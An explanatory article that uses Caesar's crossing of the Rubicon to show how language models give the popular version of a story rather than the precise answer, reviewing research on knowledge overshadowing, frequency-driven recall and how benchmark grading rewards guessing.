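# When language models give the popular story instead of the precise historical answer

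## What happened at the Rubicon, and which questions about it have exact answers

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions by generating text a word or a piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and most of what it can state about the past comes from that writing. On many historical subjects, a famous story appears in schoolbooks, magazines and many web pages, while the details that historians have worked out appear in a few specialist works. Someone who asks about one of those details may get the famous story instead.

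The problem is easiest to see with well-defined questions, whose wording determines what counts as a correct answer. Sometimes the correct answer is "the sources do not say". The popular version of an event is the account that people repeat most often, whether it is true, false or imprecise. The precise answer is the one that the evidence best supports for the question exactly as worded. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon in 49 BC is a convenient example. Its popular version is so well known that "crossing the Rubicon" now means passing any point of no return, and enough ancient writing survives to check that version.

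### The story and who told it

By the end of 50 BC Caesar had governed Cisalpine Gaul, roughly today's northern Italy, for most of a decade, and had conquered the rest of Gaul from there. His former ally Pompey had moved towards Caesar's opponents in the Senate. *Julius Caesar Crosses the Rubicon*, published by Ohio State University's Origins, traces the end of their pact to the deaths of Julia, who was Caesar's daughter and Pompey's wife, and Crassus, their third partner. On 7 January 49 BC the Senate passed an emergency decree against Caesar, who was then at Ravenna, about a day's march north of the border of his province.

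In the popular version, Caesar then comes to the Rubicon, the small river that marks the border of his province. Roman law forbids a governor to lead an army out of his province, so he halts and weighs the consequences of a civil war. Then he says "alea iacta est", "the die is cast", and crosses with a single legion, starting the civil war. Lillo Redonet (2017) tells much the same story in *How Julius Caesar Started a Big War by Crossing a Small Stream*, written for National Geographic's history magazine, with Caesar on the riverbank on 10 January and the crossing as a declaration of war.

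Neither Caesar nor the politician Cicero, the two main contemporaries whose writing survives, mentions the river. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* cites the classicist Jeffrey Beneker for Cicero's silence. A third contemporary, Gaius Asinius Pollio, was with Caesar on the riverbank and later wrote a history, now lost. In his 1907 article *Caesar at the Rubicon*, Frank thought that two later Greek authors, Plutarch and Appian, followed Pollio. The earliest surviving mention of the crossing is a single clause by Velleius Paterculus, written in the early first century AD.

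The hesitation and the remark about the die come from works written a century and a half or more after the event: Plutarch's *Pompey* and his separate life of Caesar, Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar, 32*, and Appian's *Civil Wars*. The third-century historian Cassius Dio, in *Roman History, 41*, says that Caesar left his province and came to Ariminum (now Rimini), the first town on the road south, but doesn't name any river. According to Key to Umbria, "The story had certainly grown in the re-telling".

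Translators have also added to the story. Suetonius describes a figure of great size and beauty who snatches a trumpet from a soldier, blows it and strides across the river, which settles Caesar's doubts. Robin Alington Maguire, a retired engineer and banker who writes on ancient history, points out in the second part of *How Julius Caesar Crossed the Rubicon and took Ariminum* that the Latin word for this figure, *quidam*, means only "someone". Nineteenth-century French and German translators wrote "a man", but several English translators wrote "apparition", which makes explicit the ghost that Suetonius only hints at.

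Modern historians have tried to establish details that ancient writers left vague. Ernst Badian argued in the journal *Gnomon* in 1990 that the war was already under way when Caesar reached the river. Ramsey and Raaflaub used travel times and dated letters to reconstruct the campaign day by day in *Chronological Tables for Caesar's Wars (58–45 BCE)*. World History Encyclopedia describes three small rivers that were candidates for the name Rubicon. We can use these sources to ask five questions about the popular version. Caesar settles the last one in *The Civil War*, his own account of the conflict.

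| Question | What the popular version offers | Precise answer | Source | What is wrong with the popular version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held Ariminum when Caesar reached the river? | Nobody on Caesar's side, since the war starts with the crossing | Quintus Hortensius, one of Caesar's officers, with a small advance party | Badian; Plutarch's life of Caesar | It is false, if Badian is right |
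| What did Caesar say? | "Alea iacta est" | Probably "let the die be cast", in Greek, if he said anything | Plutarch for the Greek; Suetonius has the Latin "iacta alea est"; Appian names no language | It answers another question: how does the Latin saying go? |
| On what date did he cross? | 10 January 49 BC | No ancient author records it; most scholars infer the night of 10 to 11 January | Inference from the speed of messengers; Ramsey and Raaflaub put it a night later | It is too definite |
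| Which modern river is it? | The Rubicone | Uncertain; the usual choice is the former Fiumicino, identified in 1933 | World History Encyclopedia | It is too definite |
| Does Caesar name the Rubicon in *The Civil War*? | Caesar crossed the Rubicon | No | Caesar, book 1, chapters 7 and 8 | It answers another question: what did he do? |

### Where the popular version is false

In Plutarch's life of Caesar, Caesar sends centurions and other officers ahead under Hortensius, armed only with swords, to occupy Ariminum with as little noise and bloodshed as possible. Appian adds that the men wore civilian dress and were to take the town by surprise from inside the walls. In both accounts, Caesar slips away from a dinner party in Ravenna and drives to the river only after sending these men. Badian concluded that "the civil war did not begin with Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon."

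Other scholars lean the same way. Bond (2017), in *January 10, 49 BCE*, reports an interview with the Caesar specialist Robert Morstein-Marx, who says Caesar's troops had already crossed and Caesar followed in a wagon. Fezzi, in *The Rubicon*, puts the crossing and the capture of Ariminum on the same day and calls the capture "objectively more serious".

The answer "Hortensius" is open to doubt, though. Plutarch reports the order to take Ariminum but not when the advance party arrived. He ends the episode with Caesar himself dashing into the town before daybreak and taking possession of it. Suetonius has Caesar catch up with his cohorts (infantry units, ten to a legion) at the river and does not mention an advance party.

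Maguire (2023), in the first part of *How Julius Caesar Crossed the Rubicon and Took Ariminum*, argues from this that the advance party left only a few hours before dawn. A few dozen men could hardly have held a town gate all night without support, and sending them early would have risked losing the element of surprise. On Maguire's timetable, Caesar reached the river at about 7 in the evening, briefed the party there at about 3 in the morning and sent it off at about 3.45. If that is right, Caesar's men did not yet hold Ariminum when he reached the Rubicon.

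The tactical reasoning is sensible, but no ancient text supports the timetable, and it would mean that Pollio put the advance party at the wrong point in his story. Plutarch and Appian both say Caesar gave the order before he left, and Key to Umbria calls it unlikely that anyone invented Hortensius's part. Hortensius therefore remains the best answer, though a careful reply would add that this depends on Plutarch's sequence of events.

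The question "Who held Ariminum?" is also much better defined than the broader one it bears on, "When did the civil war begin?" The broader question has no exact answer until the person asking says what counts as beginning. Someone could date the start of the war to Caesar's crossing of the border, the first occupation of a town, or the first fighting. Key to Umbria places the first fighting at Auximum, further down the coast. Ramsey and Raaflaub date Caesar's capture of Auximum to 6 February, about three and a half weeks after the crossing.

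### Where it is true of something else

The popular Latin version is close to what Suetonius wrote, with the first two words swapped. Suetonius does not specify the language Caesar used, but Plutarch says he called out in Greek, "Let the die be cast". Appian gives the same saying and describes it as a familiar phrase, but does not specify the language. The saying was a Greek proverb. Tales of Times Forgotten's *Did Julius Caesar Really Say "The Die Is Cast"?* traces it to a comedy by Menander, an Athenian playwright whom educated Romans read widely. The character who says it has just decided to get married.

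The two versions also differ in meaning. "The die is cast" describes a throw that has already happened, whereas "let the die be cast" is a command to throw. Robert Renehan argued in 1969 that Suetonius had translated the Greek correctly, as "iacta alea esto", and that a copyist later replaced the rare verb form *esto* with the everyday *est*. The Renaissance scholar Erasmus had proposed the same correction centuries earlier. Laudator Temporis Acti's *Let the Die Be Cast* (2017) reprints Renehan's argument. It is a strong argument because the Greek verb is a perfect imperative, which *esto* would match exactly, and because copyists often replaced unusual forms with common ones. David Potter, writing for Classics for All, accepts the correction and credits the Latinist Robert Kaster with demonstrating it.

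Potter thinks Caesar probably did say something of the kind, because the remark is the only point on which the various accounts of the crossing agree. That agreement is weaker evidence if the accounts all go back to Pollio, although he was there. Spencer McDaniel, who writes Tales of Times Forgotten, finds the Greek remark plausible but allows that someone may have invented the whole scene later.

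"Alea iacta est" is therefore a fair answer to "What is the Latin saying about the die?" but a poor one to "What words did Caesar speak?" The two questions are easy to confuse. Livius' *Plutarch on Caesar's Rubico crossing*, a page on an ancient history site, says that Caesar was quoting the Greek playwright Menander but gives the words in Latin.

The question about *The Civil War* has the firmest answer of the five, since anyone can check the text. In chapter 7 of the first book, Caesar makes a speech to the soldiers of the thirteenth legion, who shout that they will defend him. Chapter 8 opens, in W. A. MacDevitt's translation, with Caesar setting off "with that legion to Ariminum", where he meets the tribunes who have fled from Rome. Caesar mentions no river between the speech and his arrival. Pompey's terms, two chapters later, also refer to the town, demanding that Caesar leave Ariminum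 and go back to Gaul.

Caesar had reasons to leave the border out of his book. Potter, in the article for Classics for All, argues that Caesar wanted to avoid looking like a second Sulla, the general who had invaded Italy within living memory, and so presented the war as forced on him by his enemies. Frank called the book's opening chapters "notoriously untrustworthy". The crossing itself is not in doubt, because a legion marching from Ravenna to Ariminum had to cross the border somewhere, but saying that Caesar crossed the Rubicon doesn't answer the question about his book.

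Caesar crossed the Rubicon with only one legion, the thirteenth, and by his own account he sent for the others once he had reached Ariminum. Ramsey and Raaflaub show that his account of the timing cannot be right. The twelfth legion joined him on about 8 February after marching about 1,285 km from central Gaul. At a fast 35 km a day, with seven days of rest, the march takes 44 days, so the legion must have set out on about 23 December, almost two weeks before the Senate's decree. The orders probably left Ravenna on 8 December. "One legion" is the correct answer to "How many legions crossed with him?", but it badly misleads a reader who wants to know how large a force Caesar had set in motion.

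### Where it is more definite than the evidence

Ramsey and Raaflaub point out that Caesar gives only two exact dates in *The Civil War*, 7 January 49 BC for the emergency decree and 4 January 48 BC for his sailing from Brundisium to Greece. Historians get the date of the crossing by counting forward from the decree. A fast courier needed about three days to cover the 350 km from Rome to Ravenna, so Caesar heard the news on 10 January. If he left that evening, he crossed during the night of 10 to 11 January, which is the date scholars usually give.

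Ramsey and Raaflaub themselves prefer a slower start. In their tables, Caesar addresses his army, sets out on 11 January, marches for a day, crosses that night and occupies Ariminum on the 12th. Fezzi gives 11 or 12 January and adds that the date is uncertain. These estimates differ by about a day, largely because no surviving document settles whether Caesar left Ravenna on the day the news arrived. He may well have set out on 10 January, but the evidence is not precise enough to give that date without qualification.

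The Roman calendar had drifted so far from the seasons that January 49 BC fell in the autumn of 50 BC by modern reckoning. Ramsey and Raaflaub convert 11 January to 24 November, and Maguire converts it to 23 November. The question about the date is still well defined, but only because historians by convention mean the Roman calendar unless they specify otherwise.

The river is harder to identify. Within a decade of the crossing, Cisalpine Gaul became part of Italy, so the Rubicon no longer marked a border, and its name gradually dropped out of local use. Rivers on that stretch of coast flooded and changed course during the Middle Ages. Renaissance scholars disagreed about which one had been the Rubicon, and a forged Roman inscription beside a bridge on the Pisciatello fooled at least one of them.

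World History Encyclopedia lists the Pisciatello, the Fiumicino and the Uso as candidates for the Rubicon. The Fiumicino was officially identified as the Rubicon in 1933, under Mussolini, and now appears on maps as the Rubicone. In 1991 three Italian scholars supported this identification with the Tabula Peutingeriana, a medieval copy of a Roman road map, which puts the Rubicon 12 Roman miles (about 18 km) from Ariminum. The Fiumicino lies at that distance. The encyclopedia calls this proof but also notes that the location is still disputed. It seems more accurate to call it good evidence, since the argument depends on a distance that medieval copyists transmitted. The classicist Mary Beard writes in *SPQR* (2015) that neither the exact date of the crossing nor the location of the river is known. The popular version names the Rubicone without the uncertainty, and a reasonable reply would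 be "Probably the Rubicone, once the Fiumicino".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

In the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually follows more probable in that context. A computer repeats this process an enormous number of times. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and reply with answers.

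After this, the model cannot look things up in the training text. Only the text's effect on the weights remains. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from those weights without consulting documents. It can include long passages word for word, if they occurred often enough.

In almost every training document that contains the words "alea iacta", the next word is "est", and each occurrence adjusts the model's weights in the same direction. The sentence "Hortensius had already occupied Ariminum" appears far less often and affects the weights much less. This is the intuition behind frequency-driven recall, the tendency to produce a statement more readily the more often it, or text like it, appeared in training. The wording of the question can make this tendency worse. "Who held Ariminum when Caesar reached the Rubicon?" shares most of its words with the famous story, and only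 "who held Ariminum" sets it apart. If those three words have too little influence on the output, the model will produce something about Caesar and the die, a failure that researchers call knowledge overshadowing.

The Rubicon only illustrates the mechanism, and testing would have to show whether a particular model fails on these questions. But the example does suggest that a test should look for imprecise answers as well as false ones. Researchers have paid much attention to popular errors, which are false statements that a model repeats because they are common in its training text. Only the first of the five questions clearly invites such an error. A model that answered the other four with "alea iacta est", "10 January", "the Rubicone" and "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" might pass a check that looked only for false statements, though none of those answers would be precise.

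Retrieval changes what the model has to work with. A search system finds documents at the time of the question and places them in the model's input, ahead of the answer. The model's weights stay as they were, but it can now draw on a passage in front of it. With chapters 7 and 8 of Caesar's first book in the input, a model can see that he goes from the speech to Ariminum without a river. (To be sure that he never names it anywhere, someone has to search the whole book.)

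The difficulty is getting the right passage into the input. A search for pages containing the word "Rubicon" will return many retellings but miss the chapters that settle the fifth question, because Caesar does not use the word there. A search for the date can easily return pages that disagree. Lillo Redonet gives 10 January, Livius gives 10 or 11 January, and Fezzi gives 11 or 12 January. A disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, is called a knowledge conflict. The model can respond by picking one date or by telling the user that historians differ.

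## Why frequent statements win: the theory

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a text, a stage called pretraining. The way these predictions are scored explains much of why models give famous stories so readily. For each word in the training text, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0. Training lowers the average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss.

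### What the scoring rule rewards

Suppose a training set holds 100 passages about Caesar's arrival at the Rubicon (the numbers are invented). Of these, 95 continue by saying that the crossing began the war, and 5 by saying that his men already held Ariminum. If a model gives the famous continuation probability q and the Ariminum continuation 1 − q, the average penalty is −0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q). The penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.24 when q is 0.99, and reaches its minimum of 0.20 when q is 0.95. Raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the penalty slightly on each of the 95 passages but raises it far more on each of the other 5. A model therefore gets the lowest penalty by matching the proportions in the text, whether or not the text is right.

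If a computer drew each reply at random according to the model's probabilities, a matched model would still mention Ariminum in one reply out of 20. In practice, a setting called temperature often sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The computer raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 this means squaring them, so 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.9025 and 0.0025, and rescaling gives the famous continuation a probability of 0.9025/0.905, or about 0.997. Only about one reply in 360 then mentions Ariminum. If the computer always takes the most likely continuation, that probability rises to 1 and the 5 passages disappear from the output, although the model's probabilities still reflect them.

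### Why the count alone is not enough

This example leaves out the question. "Who held Ariminum when Caesar reached the Rubicon?" is about a subject that only the 5 passages discuss, and all 5 give the same answer. A model that matched frequencies given the whole question would answer "Hortensius" with a probability close to 1, even if there were many thousands of retellings of the popular story. To give the popular version instead, the model must also give too little weight to the words "who held Ariminum".

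The more frequent the famous story is, the more strongly those words must favour the Ariminum passages to outweigh it. Before the model takes the words into account, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the famous story. If it treats them as 10 times more typical of the Ariminum passages than of the others, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, and the story is still more likely, with a probability of about 0.66. If it treats them as 100 times more typical, the story's probability drops to 0.16.

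Lopsided text also weakens the pressure on a model to learn what the distinguishing words mean. In the 95-to-5 mixture, a model that ignores those words has an average penalty of at least 0.20, while one that uses them perfectly has almost none. In an even mixture, the penalty for ignoring them would be 0.69. With 999 retellings for every passage about Ariminum, it would be only 0.008, so learning the words would reduce the penalty by almost 90 times less than in the even mixture. A real model is better placed because it can learn what "who held" means from text about thousands of other towns.

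### Knowledge overshadowing

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) formally define this neglect of distinguishing words. They consider a popular set of m training statements, K_A, and a less popular set of n statements, K_B. All the statements share some words, X_share. Those in K_A also contain the distinguishing words x_a and lead to the output Y_a, while those in K_B contain x_b and lead to Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when a model receives X_share with x_b but produces Y_a.

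In the Rubicon case, X_share could be "when Caesar reached the Rubicon". The popular set adds "what did he say" and leads to "the die is cast", and the less popular set adds "who held Ariminum" and leads to "Hortensius". If a model asked who held Ariminum replies "the die is cast", it has given the answer to the other question. This can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true. In the paper's example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names Kim Jong Un.

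An earlier version of the work, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), has a simpler formula. For a prompt that contains two conditions, A and B, A overshadows B if p(y | AB) ≃ p(y | A), meaning that the model's answers are about as likely with B in the prompt as without it. We can test this directly by deleting "who held Ariminum" and seeing whether the probabilities change. The later paper builds a decoding method on that comparison.

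Zhang and colleagues measure the effect with the relative hallucination rate, R = HR/RR. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model gives Y_a when Y_a is correct. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives Y_a when Y_b is correct. If a model answers "the die is cast" in 90 of 100 trials of the question about Caesar's words, and in 36 of 100 trials of the question about Ariminum, R is 0.36/0.90, or 0.4. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model knows the popular fact. With the same 36 errors but a recall rate of only 0.45, R would be 0.8. R counts only the errors in which the model gives Y_a, so a model that always answered "Mark Antony" to the Ariminum question would have an R of zero despite always being wrong.

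Two ratios describe the training statements. Relative popularity, P, is m/n. Relative length, L, is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. Counted in words, "Who held Ariminum when Caesar reached the Rubicon?" has an L of 8/3, or about 2.7. Adding forty words about the river would raise L to 16. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box, it answered that the chance of finding the cat alive was 0%, but when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%. This example is a single pair of prompts, and their main evidence comes from controlled training runs, in which R rose with the logarithms of P, L and model size.

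They also offer a theoretical explanation in the form of a generalisation bound, which is a ceiling on a model's error on new examples of a kind it has trained on. Leaving out constants, the bound for the popular set is:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + 2μ × complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Complexity measures how easily models of this type could fit random noise, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor μ measures how sharply the loss responds to changes in the model's output, and in Zhang and colleagues' derivation it shrinks as L grows. The last term shrinks as m grows; if δ is 0.05, it is 0.17 for 50 popular statements and 0.017 for 5,000. More copies and longer shared wording therefore reduce the bound, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as better generalisation from the popular pattern. They explain overshadowing as this generalisation going too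 far, so that the model applies the pattern to questions where it does not belong.

The derivation assumes that the distinguishing text is a single token (a word or piece of a word), that the less popular set stays at a fixed size, and that training has nearly finished, so the model's probabilities are close to the frequencies in the data. Even then, the bound covers only the popular set. It has no term for errors on K_B, the less popular set, so a model could satisfy it and still answer both the question about Caesar's words and the one about Ariminum perfectly. The step from "generalises well" to "overshadows" is therefore an interpretation, although the 2024 version supports it with experiments in which hallucination rates rose along with a measure of generalisation. The bound also falls with the square root of m, whereas the training runs showed a logarithmic pattern, and it holds complexity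 constant, so it cannot explain why larger models did worse.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, model the competition between the two answers. In their example, a prompt describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and asks whether this is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The model may still choose Einstein, because text about special relativity so often names him. They prove that the odds of the shortcut answer over the correct one are at least roughly the ratio of how often the two associations appear in pretraining. With the invented numbers above, that ratio would be 19 to 1.

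This result depends heavily on assuming that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which is very close to assuming the neglect that needs explaining. Hu and colleagues also give a weaker, more believable version, in which the prompt can shift the odds only by a limited factor, so a candidate with a large enough advantage in frequency still wins. They add that a model may avoid the error if it has often seen the competing cues together and learned which one matters in which context. The Rubicon may be such a case, since Plutarch mentions the river and the order to take Ariminum within a few lines of each other.

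Hu and colleagues also found evidence that models do not simply prefer famous names. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models 2,925 questions, each asking which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one fact that ruled out the wrong candidate. In 61.3% of the questions, the wrong candidate was the more famous, judged by Wikipedia page views, page length and links. The models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting, for example, got 8.2% of them wrong, compared with 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut comes from the association between a person and a particular attribute, such as a prize or an institution. They had no access to the training data, however, and do not claim that frequency is the only cause. For the Rubicon, this suggests that Caesar's fame matters less than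 how often the words "reached the Rubicon" are followed by the line about the die.

### Scarce facts and rewarded guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, is about why a model states plausible falsehoods at all, even after training on text with no errors. Competition between facts plays almost no part in the paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

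Kalai and colleagues start with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when half are true statements from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that rarely generated errors would sort well, so a model must generate errors where sorting well is impossible. They prove that its error rate is at least about twice its rate of missorting, less some small corrections. Spelling causes few errors because it has patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays have no pattern, so a model cannot recognise a correct one that it has never seen.

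The paper uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model has never seen. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The theorem subtracts terms that shrink as the training set grows, so with 100 million training examples the guaranteed minimum is about 18%. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many facts are unseen, and a model may well have memorised many of them. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because the training text repeats each one many times.

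The proof also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as in the 95-to-5 example. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would not be calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

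Kalai and colleagues argue that models would abstain more often if they were graded differently. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of naming the right officer at Ariminum. Under ordinary grading, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such penalties in the question itself.

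An experiment in the *Nature* version shows how ordinary grading can discourage a remedy for errors, which is to have a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. On 4,326 short factual questions, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but with a one-point penalty for errors it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models tested at every penalty level. This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but the experiment did not measure how many of the errors in released models come from that pressure.

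### What the theories predict for the Rubicon

Neither theory makes a prediction about Caesar in particular, but each one suggests what to expect from the five questions.

| Question | If overshadowing is the cause | If scarcity and grading are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Who held Ariminum? | A piece of the famous story | An invented officer, if the text names Hortensius too rarely |
| What did Caesar say? | The Latin saying | Little error, since writers quote the remark so often |
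| On what date did he cross? | No clear prediction | One definite date, because hedging earns nothing |
| Which modern river is it? | No clear prediction | "The Rubicone", for the same reason |
| Does Caesar name the river in *The Civil War*? | "Yes", with the book's title neglected | A guess, with an even chance of being right |

Overshadowing explains little about the date and river questions because the popular version answers them exactly as worded. They contain no distinguishing words for a model to neglect, and the 95-to-5 arithmetic applies unchanged.

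The two explanations differ most clearly on Hortensius. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model can get a fact wrong even when that fact is not rare, if a competing fact is much more common. Their theory predicts more errors about Ariminum if someone added another million retellings of the crossing to the training text and left the passages about Hortensius alone. The scarcity argument gives no reason to expect a change. It also applies to whole classes of unrelated facts, such as birthdays, and cannot establish that a model will get any single one wrong. Plutarch's life of Caesar is available online in several translations, so the training text probably mentions Hortensius more than once.

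The two kinds of error should also look different when a question is repeated. A model that has never learned a fact will tend to guess differently each time. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in May 2025, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. An overshadowed model should return the same famous answer each time. Checking whether two answers agree would then catch the invented officer but not the error about the die. Results on the scientist questions support this. Hu and colleagues tested three methods that measure uncertainty in a small Llama model's answers, and the methods scored 0.53 to 0.58 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

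Kalai and colleagues discuss one case in which a model can't use the word that distinguishes two prompts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" as input when predicting "her mind" or "his mind". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A modern model has the whole question in its input, so any neglect of "who held Ariminum" is learned.

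*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that models recall more facts as they grow and as a topic becomes more frequent, and cites an estimate that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter (one of its weights). Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, but both findings can be true. A larger model is more likely to have stored Hortensius's name, but if the overshadowing results carry over to ordinary text, it may also be more likely to give the famous story instead.

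### What the theories leave out

Both theories leave out false statements in the training text. Zhang and colleagues chose to train on data they treated as true, and Kalai and colleagues mention errors copied from the text but don't analyze them formally. Popular errors therefore need the simpler explanation, that the loss rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to point out that a wrong answer is not always a random guess.

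Answers whose only fault is being too definite also fit the theory badly. Kalai and colleagues sort replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", and acknowledge that this ignores degrees of error and uncertainty. "10 January" could count as correct or incorrect, depending on how strict the grader is. They also exclude questions whose meaning depends on something the user has not stated, which would rule out "When did the civil war begin?"

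The largest omission is the effect of training on human preferences. In this later stage, people compare pairs of replies, and the model is trained to make the kind they prefer more likely. Its probabilities then no longer have to match the text. Kalai and colleagues reprint 2023 results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after this later training. The 0.95 in the example could therefore rise or fall. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which raters can often recognise as false. But a rater who knows only the popular version of the Rubicon story might well mark down a reply that named Hortensius.

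## Experiments that control how often a fact appears in training

In the best-known early study of how frequency affects recall, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on factual questions correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity. *Predictable Confabulations* shows a similar pattern in 38 newer models. Each model was asked to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and for 37 of the models, the references tended to be better on topics with a larger literature.

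Correlations like these can't show that repetition itself causes a model to learn a fact. Writers also tend to describe a famous fact in more ways and connect it to more facts, and either could help a model learn it. *Predictable Confabulations* acknowledges this and calls for controlled training, in which researchers write the training text themselves and decide how often each fact appears.

### The log-linear law

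Zhang and colleagues ran such an experiment with meaningless text. They drew tokens at random from a model's vocabulary and arranged them into sets of "statements". Each set had one rare statement and several popular ones that shared some of its tokens but led to a different answer.

The experiments varied P, the ratio of popular to rare statements, from 2:1 to 100:1, with 100 sets at each ratio. Other runs varied L, the relative length of the shared wording, from 1:1 to 100:1, and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. P and L each stayed at 5:1 when not being tested.

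The relative hallucination rate R, which measures how readily a model gives the popular answer to the rare question, rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each variable. For popularity, the law is:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Here α is the slope and P_c is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. The laws for length and model size have the same form, with their own constants. Under the law for P, each doubling of P adds the same amount to R, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. If the law held for the Rubicon, another thousand retellings of the story would barely change R because there are already so many, but doubling the number of passages about Hortensius would halve P and lower R by the amount that one doubling adds. The line has to flatten eventually, since an R above 1 would mean that the model gives the famous answer more often to the wrong question than to the right one.

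The 2024 version of the work gives rates for a very similar experiment. The table shows R, in percent, for Llama-2 and five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that share one design.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
| Pythia 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
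| Pythia 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

R rises with the ratio in every row. At a ratio of 100:1, Llama-2 gave the popular answer to the rare question as often as it did to the popular question, even though the rare statement was in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the law's predictions on ordinary English. They trained existing models further (fine-tuning) on seven tasks, built mostly from invented facts. In one example from the location task, the answer is "Dubai" for five unrelated events and "Istanbul" for a sixth, in which the toy maker Majorette moves its headquarters. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the measured rate on average, so for a measured rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be about 46% or 54%.

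That accuracy is impressive, but each ratio in these tasks has only ten sets, and so only ten rare statements. The 2024 figures from Zhang and colleagues also fit the law less neatly. At a ratio of 10:1, Llama-2 had an R of 78.5% on random tokens but only 45.7% on questions about when an event happened. Differences in length may explain part of that gap. Each doubling of the ratio also failed to add the same amount to R. On the time questions, Llama-2's R rose by 8.4 points from 25:1 to 50:1 and by 11.7 from 50:1 to 100:1. On random tokens it rose by 10.1 and then 3.7, as it reached the ceiling. These experiments give good evidence that R rises with the ratio, but much weaker evidence that it follows this particular curve.

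Exactly how the models were trained is also unclear. The main text of the 2025 paper describes training from scratch on 19.6 million tokens, but one of its tables lists 1.96 million, and its appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama-2 on the random-token data. The 2024 version describes its experiments as fine-tuning. The random statements would be new to a model either way, but a fine-tuned model also keeps tendencies from its earlier training.

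### Checks against real training text

Zhang and colleagues also looked for overshadowing in a model trained on ordinary text. They chose OLMo-7B because its training corpus, Dolma, is public, so they could count how often two conditions occur together in it. They then asked the model for people who met both conditions. When asked for outstanding male nurses, OLMo gave a list that included a soccer player and a woman. Dolma mentions female nurses about 22 times as often as male nurses (112,177 to 5,124). When asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein, although the corresponding counts were much closer (11,365 to 7,265).

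The probe is a useful illustration of the law but doesn't test it, because all five of its prompts produced errors. Without prompts that OLMo answered correctly, nobody can tell whether lopsided counts predict its failures. The counts are also doubtful. The count for female AI scientists was zero, yet OLMo's answer included Fei-Fei Li, who is one, so Dolma must contain relevant text that the count missed.

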